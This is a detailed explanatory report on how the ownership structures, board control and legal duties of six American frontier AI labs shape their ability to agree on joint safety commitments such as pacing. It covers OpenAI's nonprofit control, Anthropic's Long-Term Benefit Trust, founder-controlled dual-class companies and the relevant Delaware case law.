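# How the ownership of frontier AI labs affects their coordination on safety standards

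## Who owns and controls the frontier labs, and what they are asked to agree on

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Six American companies matter most here: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; Meta; Microsoft; and SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026. They compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Governments, researchers and some of the labs' staff have asked them to cooperate on safety by testing models in comparable ways, warning each other of dangers and perhaps slowing development together.

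These companies have very different owners. A charity appoints OpenAI's board, a trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each control a company through shares with extra votes. It is an open question whether this mixture helps or hinders cooperation. The word "ownership" is too broad to be useful in answering it, because it covers at least three separate things.

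### Profits, votes and duties

Cash-flow rights are an owner's claim on a company's profits or sale value. Control rights are the power to appoint or remove directors, or to veto decisions. Directors' legal duty is what the law requires them to pursue, regardless of who appointed them. In a family business, the same people usually hold both kinds of rights, and the directors owe their duty to them, but some frontier labs separate all three.

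Anthropic is the clearest case of ownership being separate from control. Amazon holds 14.6% of its shares, worth about $161 billion at the offer price of $83, and Google holds 13.4%, worth about $147 billion, according to figures Lichtenberg (2026) took from the company's final prospectus for *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. None of those shares carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake, and its special class of stock has no economic value. The directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

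Cash-flow rights determine who loses money when a lab delays a product. Control rights determine who can dismiss an executive for agreeing to the delay, or for refusing it. Directors' legal duty limits the reasons a board can give for its decisions. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors of an ordinary company who face a direct trade-off between safety and profit should choose profit. In practice, courts give boards considerable discretion, and a board can often defend a safety measure as good for the company in the long run. The duty therefore probably affects coordination less than the other two, at least for decisions that do not threaten the business.

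### The legal forms

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. This legal form alone constrains a company only loosely. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext, and that little in the statutes would stop it. A company can also give up the status quietly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation.

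In a capped-profit company, investors can earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI's for-profit arm had this form from 2019 to 2025. The cap was meant to weaken the incentive to pursue very large profits. OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, however, judged the size of the cap to be "not transparent". None of the six labs has a cap today.

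Nonprofit control means that a charity appoints the board of a for-profit company, whatever share of the equity it holds. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, though it holds less than a quarter of the shares. Its financial interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation therefore has more to give away if OpenAI prospers, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. Despite these different incentives, this report calls both companies mission-controlled labs because a body with a public mission chooses all or part of each board.

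A dual-class company issues shares with unequal votes, which lets founders control it while owning a minority of the shares. At SpaceX, each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares outstanding in mid-October, so Class B makes up 39% of the shares and 87% of the votes. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk controls their votes.

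When a lab is a subsidiary of a listed company, as Google DeepMind is of Alphabet, the parent appoints its leaders and sets its budget. The head of the lab can argue for a safety agreement, but the parent has to honor it. Alphabet has other businesses, so it could withstand a delay that would hurt a company whose only business is AI.

A state stake is equity in a company held by a government or a sovereign fund, with or without voting rights. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes one such proposal. A government can also hold a golden share, which lets it veto named decisions and need not entitle it to any profits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest a milder option, in which the government appoints one or a few of the company's directors. This would give regulators information and a voice, but not control.

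### Holdings in December 2026

| Lab | Legal form | Who picks the board | Largest holders | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove all directors | Microsoft, about 23%; OpenAI Foundation, about 22.5% | No; share offering delayed until 2027 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Largest outside holders: Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4% (both without votes) | Yes, since November 19, 2026 |
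| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed company | Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes | Alphabet, 100% | Only through Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary company with dual-class shares | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes | Mark Zuckerberg; large fund managers | Yes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company, one vote per share | Shareholders; none has control | Large fund managers, such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Yes |
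| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Ordinary company with dual-class shares | Class B holders, in practice Elon Musk, elect a majority; all shareholders elect the rest | Elon Musk, 48.4% of shares and over 82% of votes on June 30, 2026 | Yes, since June 12, 2026 |

Several of these stakes are changing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held 27% and the Foundation 26%; both stakes have since shrunk to the figures in the table. Musk's 48.4% comes from a regulatory filing that InternetUA's *Маск володіє 48,4% SpaceX* (2026) relays from Reuters. SpaceX has issued more shares since then, so if Musk still has the same 6.42 billion shares, including options, his stake is now closer to 46% or 47%. The whole row may change if SpaceX combines with Tesla. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, reported in October that both boards had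 formed committees to explore this. Amazon holds notes that would raise its share of Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all, but a cap on its stake currently limits conversion.

Listing the companies in separate rows also makes them look more independent than they are. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder and bought Anthropic stock in November 2026. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as Claude customers. Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". These cross-holdings do not give the companies a ready-made channel for safety agreements. A company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins, which in principle could make a race less intense. But Amazon and Google have no votes they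 could use to press Anthropic for restraint, and both earn more from renting it chips the faster it grows.

### Standards, information and joint commitments

Common standards are rules or tests that several labs apply in the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would respond. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the standard was limited, but it gave outsiders a common type of document to compare.

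Information sharing means labs tell each other about dangerous capabilities, weaknesses in their safeguards, or incidents. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, signed an agreement to do this. Such sharing doesn't delay products, but it can embarrass a firm or reveal something about its next model.

The most demanding requests are for joint commitments, promises that several labs make together or that each makes on condition that the others keep it. The main example is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will embed outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will do the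 rest of what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

The condition is understandable because one lab's caution adds little safety if its rivals press on and a dangerous system from any of them would harm everyone. The cautious lab also bears all the disadvantages of slowing down. McDonnell and Rozenshtein make this argument about OpenAI and Anthropic, and they add that a slower lab may lose investors to companies promising higher returns and engineers to companies doing more exciting work. Anthropic's account of its own prospects is consistent with their argument. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

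Computing contracts also make it more expensive for a lab to slow down. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. A lab that slowed down would have to keep paying these bills out of lower revenue. An agreement would not remove that cost, but it could stop the cost from falling on one company alone, since a delay that every lab observes would leave their ranking roughly unchanged.

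Such agreements are hard to sustain even among companies that want them. A lab that secretly breaks a pacing agreement gains most when the others keep it, and outsiders cannot easily see what a lab does in a training run. A deal among the six American companies would also leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Competition authorities may object, too, when rivals agree to hold back products.

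Control rights also complicate coordination, because a promise lasts only as long as the people who made it, or successors who agree with them, stay in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within about a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Another lab that had relied on that board's word would have had to deal with a different board. Founder control is less likely to change hands, but it makes a commitment depend on one person's continued goodwill.

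### Two hypotheses

One view is that differences in ownership make agreement harder. A trust, a charity, a founder and fund managers are unlikely to object equally to a six-month delay. Any agreement that needs all of them has to satisfy the least willing, so it tends to require little more than that company would have done anyway. A shareholder-owned lab may also suspect a mission-controlled rival of proposing rules it already meets in order to burden everyone else, while the mission-controlled lab may doubt that an ordinary board will keep a promise once it becomes expensive. If this view is right, agreements should be weakest where the membership is most mixed, and refusals should depend more on the type of owner than on, say, a lab's size or its position in the race.

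The opposite view is that a few mission-bound labs make agreement easier by going first. A board that does not answer to shareholders can accept a commercial disadvantage for a while. This shows that a safeguard is workable, gives other labs a text to copy, and removes their excuse that no competitor does it. OpenAI's charter includes a similar promise, the "assist clause", to stop competing with a safety-conscious project in the late stages of development and help it instead. On this view, mission-controlled labs should adopt safeguards earlier, and others should follow without a law to make them. The early movers should also keep their safeguards when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. This last prediction is the most doubtful. McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought in 2024 that competition was already making OpenAI look like an ordinary technology company, and Anthropic's refusal to slow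 down alone suggests that even a lab with an unusual board will go first only up to a point.

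## What the governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic allow

A safety agreement between rival labs needs someone with the authority to sign it, and lasts only if nobody with greater authority cancels it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, several documents divide that authority among managers, directors and shareholders, and at OpenAI two state governments also have a say. OpenAI's documents also include an explicit promise about rivals.

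### OpenAI's charter and the profit cap

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was still only a nonprofit. In the assist clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI here means roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. The charter left the terms to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's leaders worried that the last stage of development would otherwise become a race with too little time for safety.

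This promise is narrower than a pacing agreement. It commits one lab to stop competing and help the leader, but it does not require the leader to slow down, and it does not cover a case where several labs are roughly level. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough.

OpenAI capped investors' profits in 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary because donations could not pay for frontier models. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Until they reached the cap, investors had the same interest in fast growth as any other shareholder, so the cap did little to make a six-month delay more acceptable to them. It would have mattered mainly if OpenAI had become so valuable that investors reached their limits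 and stopped caring who earned the rest.

Another part of the 2019 arrangement, the priority of mission over profit, was probably more useful for cooperation. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the subsidiary's duty to the mission and the charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors had therefore accepted in advance that helping a rival might destroy the company's value. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's license. In principle, the nonprofit could have kept its most advanced system off the market without breaking the contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner.

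### The October 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit did separate charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, agreeing that the nonprofit would keep control, and completed the revised restructuring on October 28 that year.

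The revised deal still ended the profit caps. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and other critics of the plan, the nonprofit had reportedly held about 2% of the equity plus the right to all profits above the caps. It exchanged these for a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It also lost its special claim to govern AGI.

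*Not For Private Gain* warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. The warrant alone probably has little effect. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, so a pause of a few months would rarely determine whether the condition is met. The Foundation's ordinary shares are the larger concern, since they lose value whenever investors expect a slowdown to hurt the company.

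The two attorneys general obtained about 20 commitments in exchange for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation keeps its power over the PBC's board as long as it holds a special class of stock called Class N. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the company.

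Other shareholders have one way to intervene, which is to dismiss directors. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation allows this by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation and Microsoft each hold a little under a quarter of the shares. If each share carries one vote, the rest could not remove a director over the Foundation's objection without Microsoft's help. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors angry about a safety agreement could therefore put pressure on the board, but they would struggle to take control of it.

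The conditions also require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This is stricter than the balancing the law normally requires of a PBC, but it does not cover every decision that affects safety. For example, Not For Private Gain regrets that it leaves out lobbying, which matters when labs decide whether to support a common rule.

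The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has the most direct power over safety. The California Attorney General required a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can observe all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

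The committee's authority over training is less certain. Its remit covers the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the strongest power named in the agreement is over release. A pacing agreement might limit the size of training runs or the use of AI in research, months before there is anything to release. The committee's authority also depends on a resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not made public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

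The Foundation is a weaker outside check than these powers suggest, because most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director from outside the PBC's board. The overlap helps coordination in one way, because the Foundation is unlikely to block a safety agreement that the PBC's directors have accepted. But if the PBC's directors refuse an agreement for commercial reasons, mostly the same people would have to overrule them.

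### Does the stop-and-assist promise still bind anyone?

The assist clause survived the restructuring in a weaker legal form. One of the Delaware Department of Justice's conditions is that the PBC use the charter's principles, and California's agreement requires the PBC to publish the charter as a description of those principles. A lawyer in the Delaware office told the Financial Times that the charter was "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has renewed the promise, but that the clause does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

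The two attorneys general are therefore the only outsiders with a plausible means of enforcing the clause. They could argue that OpenAI had broken its agreement with the state if it ignored the clause when its trigger was plainly met. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it agreed to use the charter's principles, which include technical leadership as well as cooperation, and that continuing to compete was faithful to them. A rival lab could not bring this case under California's agreement, which applies only to the parties. Competition law might also forbid some forms of assistance.

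*OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's work as guided by five core principles, beginning with democratization, whereas its charter has four headings. The new list makes it harder to predict which text the board would consult if a competitor were close to AGI, though it does not release OpenAI from its agreement with California, which ends only if both parties consent in writing. A rival should treat the assist clause as a statement of intent that two public officials might choose to enforce.

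### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's statement of purpose makes no comparable promise to rivals. The company relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors through a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust began with the right to elect one of five directors and would gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of its members since February 2026.

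*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and that trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The four trustees in October were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

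The trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board does not guarantee that it has one at any given time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could therefore have lacked a majority in a vote on a contested safety agreement simply because the trustees had been slow to fill a seat. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

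Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. If Anthropic decided to help a competitor by giving it a model, the trustees would probably hear of it in time to object through their directors.

A supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under a provision the trust's designers called a "failsafe". The Future of Life Institute reports that the required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to this provision and to another that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. The post raised the concern that the trust, which is meant to restrain investors, might last only as long as they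 tolerate it.

The public record did not settle that worry before the IPO. The certificate that loops read in October gave stockholders no way to overrule the trust, and converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

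### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

The IPO gave the founders more power and public investors very little. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven of them own. This majority, which new share issues cannot dilute, lets them fill the three board seats outside the trust's control without anyone else's support. The Class A shares, the kind Anthropic sold to the public, together carry the remaining 49.9% of the vote.

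*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so it could outlast the founders' share.

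Interpretations differ on how much the trust controls in the meantime. Zinner stresses that the founders' 50.1% does not let them elect the whole board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company anyway, and reads the prospectus to mean that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic created Class E stock to give employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the failsafe that once protected stockholders in general is now controlled mainly by insiders.

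This protects Anthropic well against pressure from outside investors to abandon a safety agreement. Amazon and Google have no votes, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic is less protected if the founders and staff want to withdraw. They might overrule the trustees, and unlike the trustees, they have money at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion each.

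### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so the state's statute sets the legal minimum. As Frazier quotes it, the statute requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected and the public benefit, without ranking them or setting how much profit to give up. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board could meet it whether it joined a six-month slowdown or refused to.

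The companies' stated purposes add little precision. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to humanity with a very similar one from Google DeepMind, which is not a public benefit corporation. Since a lab owned by an ordinary corporation can adopt such language, the wording alone gives rivals little reason to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to behave differently.

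Only stockholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million, since 2% of the company was worth more than $20 billion at the offer price. Amazon and Google could qualify even though their shares carry no votes. But stockholders could sue the board for neglecting profits as easily as for neglecting humanity, and the lenient test would make either case hard to win.

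Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has been able to give up that status through an ordinary amendment to its certificate of incorporation, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting stock approves. Approval previously took two-thirds. Anthropic's founders could supply the stockholder majority alone, but the board would first have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of its directors. The certificate may also add further requirements. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to change the article that states its public benefit, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of mission.

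OpenAI's deals also require more reporting than the statute does. A Delaware PBC must report on its public benefit to its stockholders, but not to the public. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires it to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. A rival could in theory use these reports to check whether OpenAI was keeping a promise, but the agreement does not specify what OpenAI must disclose in them about safety.

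### Weiss's case for and against these structures

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, gives the most systematic account of why a company might adopt such arrangements and why they might fail. Entrepreneurs and investors normally control a startup, and both profit from its growth. Giving control to people with no financial stake should free safety decisions from the pressure to grow. Capping profits should reduce that pressure, and a flexible legal form should protect directors who put the public first. Weiss thinks policymakers should encourage these arrangements only if they change what companies do and don't drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. He doubts that the existing models meet either condition.

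His main objection is that formal control is only part of control. A startup depends on whoever supplies its money, computing power and expertise, and those people can pressure the mission's guardians even if they have no votes. Even guardians with perfect motives may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job.

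Anthropic's contracts show how such pressure might arise over a slowdown. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD paid half of that at the IPO, but Anthropic could wait longer for the rest if it slowed its expansion. There is no evidence that suppliers have used these contracts to influence safety decisions. Their leverage is limited for now because the IPO and a private share sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion, more than enough to cover the year's bills. The pressure would be harder to resist after a bad quarter, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue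 target.

Weiss also questions the guardians' competence, because some unsafe decisions come from misunderstanding the technology rather than from greed, and outsiders usually know less than founders do. This matters for joint commitments because someone has to judge whether a rival's promise can be verified and whether a proposed limit would reduce risk. OpenAI's two independent Foundation directors have technical backgrounds in AI. Anthropic's trustees are distinguished in other fields, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

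His criticism of profit caps helps explain why removing OpenAI's cap may have mattered less than critics feared. Large technology companies often invest to gain early access to a product or to sell computing power, and a cap on dividends and share gains doesn't change those motives. Safety measures often cost money now and protect a company's value later, so a cap that keeps investors from sharing in that later value can even give them less reason to support such measures.

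Weiss accepts that the argument about costs is weaker for these two labs than for startups in general. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he says that they have an unusual concentration of talent and fame, and that two companies are too few to support general conclusions. Anthropic's offering and the accompanying private sale raised nearly $120 billion from buyers who gained almost no control, so an unusual structure evidently does not deter investors, at least when the lab is famous and the market is strong.

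Another critic, the law professor Jesse Fried, fears the opposite problem. He told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's could do "whatever they wanted" at the expense of its parent company, Unilever, and was hard to remove. That is a defect for an investor, but guardians who are hard to remove would be an advantage for a rival deciding whether to trust a promise. Weiss's evidence suggests that guardians at AI labs are more likely to have too little protection from removal than too much.

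### Who could sign, block or break a joint commitment

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | Managers, with the PBC board's support | Managers, with the board's support |
| Who can block it | The PBC board; probably also the Foundation's safety committee | The board, where the trust can elect four of seven directors |
| Who can replace directors | The Foundation; two-thirds of shareholders can also remove some each year | The trust for four seats; the founders, in practice, for three |
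| Who can overrule the mission body | Nobody, unless the Foundation gives up its special stock | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus |
| Who can go to court | The attorneys general; holders of 2% of the shares | Stockholders with shares worth $2 million |
| Any duty to cooperate with rivals | The assist clause, enforceable at most by the attorneys general | None in the statement of purpose |

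Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were offered a deal in which all six American labs would hold back their next models for six months. These corporate documents would allow them to accept, provided the deal was lawful under competition law, but would not require them to. The assist clause would not apply because it concerns helping a single leader. A general duty to benefit humanity could be used to argue for or against the deal, since directors could sincerely believe that a pause would let less careful developers catch up.

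The two boards would have to apply different tests, though. If the agreement counted as a safety issue, OpenAI's directors could not refuse it on the grounds that it would cost shareholders money, and would need a reason connected with the mission. Anthropic's directors could openly weigh lost revenue against the public benefit. In this narrow respect OpenAI has the stricter rule, despite Anthropic's reputation as the more cautious company. The rule's strength depends on whether the directors, or an attorney general, are willing to challenge a commercial motive presented as concern for the mission.

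Either company could leave an agreement about as easily as it joined. If its board withdrew, the mission body's main remedy would be to replace directors, which takes longer than deciding to resume training. OpenAI's safety committee could act faster by stopping a release. Other labs would have no remedy unless they had signed an enforceable contract.

A lab that wanted to reassure its rivals could give an outsider the power to enforce its commitments. OpenAI's agreement with California is a partial model, because OpenAI cannot end it alone. A pacing commitment in a similar agreement would be harder to drop than an internal safety policy, which a company can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But California could demand such terms only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure. Anthropic has always been a company, so it would have to accept such terms voluntarily.

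## What the governing documents of shareholder-owned and founder-controlled labs allow

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX have no charity or trust that could insist on a safety agreement or veto one. Their directors answer to whoever holds the voting shares, which at Microsoft means a large number of investors and at the others one or two founders. Corporate law does not bar these companies from signing an agreement just because it would cost them a lot of money, although people often infer that it does.

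### Who holds the votes

Shareholders would not normally vote on a safety agreement, but their votes determine who sits on the board that would have to support it.

At Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% in April 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*. Together they can elect the whole board. If they took opposite sides on an agreement, either would need about half of the remaining votes to win.

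Mark Zuckerberg can decide a majority shareholder vote at Meta alone, because he holds 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement*. The share counts in the same document imply that he owns only about 13.5% of the company. If a delay cut Meta's value by $100 billion, he would lose about $13.5 billion and other shareholders would lose the rest. He is therefore freer than a sole owner to pursue aims other than profit, such as safety or winning a race.

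Elon Musk has the firmest control, with about 82% of SpaceX's votes. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A#2*), Class B shareholders can elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, complained that buyers of the public shares would have "little or no voice".

Microsoft is the only one of the four where ordinary investors could replace the board, and where the board could dismiss the chief executive without a founder's consent.

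### What "controlled company" status changes

Nasdaq's rules define a company as "controlled" if one person, or a group acting together, holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX intends to use some of these exemptions and does not expect its pay and nominating committee to be fully independent. Meta also qualifies for the exemptions but chooses not to use them. In 2026, 11 of Meta's 12 director nominees and seven of Alphabet's ten were independent.

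Directors are independent in this sense if they have no job at the company and no business tie that would interfere with their judgment. They can still be dismissed, and Zuckerberg could replace all 11 of Meta's independent directors at the next annual election. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent board oversight, but at a founder-controlled company the founder can remove directors who question him.

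The committees at Alphabet and Meta also have modest powers. Their listed duties are mostly to review, monitor and recommend. Neither company lists a committee power to halt a model's release, which OpenAI's safety committee has. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and it met once that year. Meta assigns compliance of its generative AI products to its audit and privacy committee. It also has a separate risk and strategy committee, founded in June 2025, which met twice in its first seven months.

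### What directors may give up for safety

Delaware law governs Alphabet and Meta. It requires directors to inform themselves properly (the duty of care) and to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have done both. A shareholder who challenges a decision must overcome that presumption, usually with evidence of a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness, and cannot do so just by showing that the decision lost money.

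In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued the president of the Chicago Cubs for refusing to install lights for night games, although other baseball teams drew larger crowds with them. The shareholder alleged that the president cared more about the neighborhood and about baseball as a daytime sport than about profit. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case, partly because a declining neighborhood might hurt the club in the long run.

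An AI company could give stronger reasons for a six-month delay. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke harsh regulation. A joint commitment is easier to defend than a unilateral one, because rivals would wait too. Delaware courts have also given boards a reason to take safety seriously. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of an ice cream maker after its contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

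*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) limits how far controlling stockholders can put other goals ahead of stockholder value. Craigslist's two controlling stockholders ran the classified-ads site largely as a public service, and eBay owned 28.4% of it. When eBay launched a competing site, the two adopted measures that diluted eBay's stake and made its shares harder to sell as a block. They defended one of these, a "poison pill", as a way to protect Craigslist's culture from future owners. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down, refusing to accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" sought not to maximize the company's economic value for its stockholders.

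The court objected to Craigslist's controllers using a defensive measure against another stockholder for a purpose they admitted was not financial. It did not order Craigslist to charge for its free listings, so the ruling is narrower than people sometimes suggest. A lab's board would face a similar legal risk if it recorded that it expected an agreement to make stockholders permanently poorer and was signing for humanity's sake. An open-ended promise never to build the most profitable systems would be hard to justify on any other grounds, but a temporary delay with a documented business reason would probably survive a legal challenge.

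A shareholder-owned lab can therefore legally sign most of the agreements under discussion. Investor opposition is a more plausible obstacle, but mainly at Microsoft. Investors who disliked a slowdown at Meta or SpaceX could not remove the person who agreed to it. They could sell their shares, and the lower price would make it harder to recruit staff with stock.

### Leaving Delaware

SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Musk moved Tesla and some of his other companies there after a Delaware judge voided his pay package, according to Japan Today's *Meta mulling incorporation shift to Texas*. Texas has written the business judgment rule into its statutes, so to win a case against a SpaceX director, a shareholder must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

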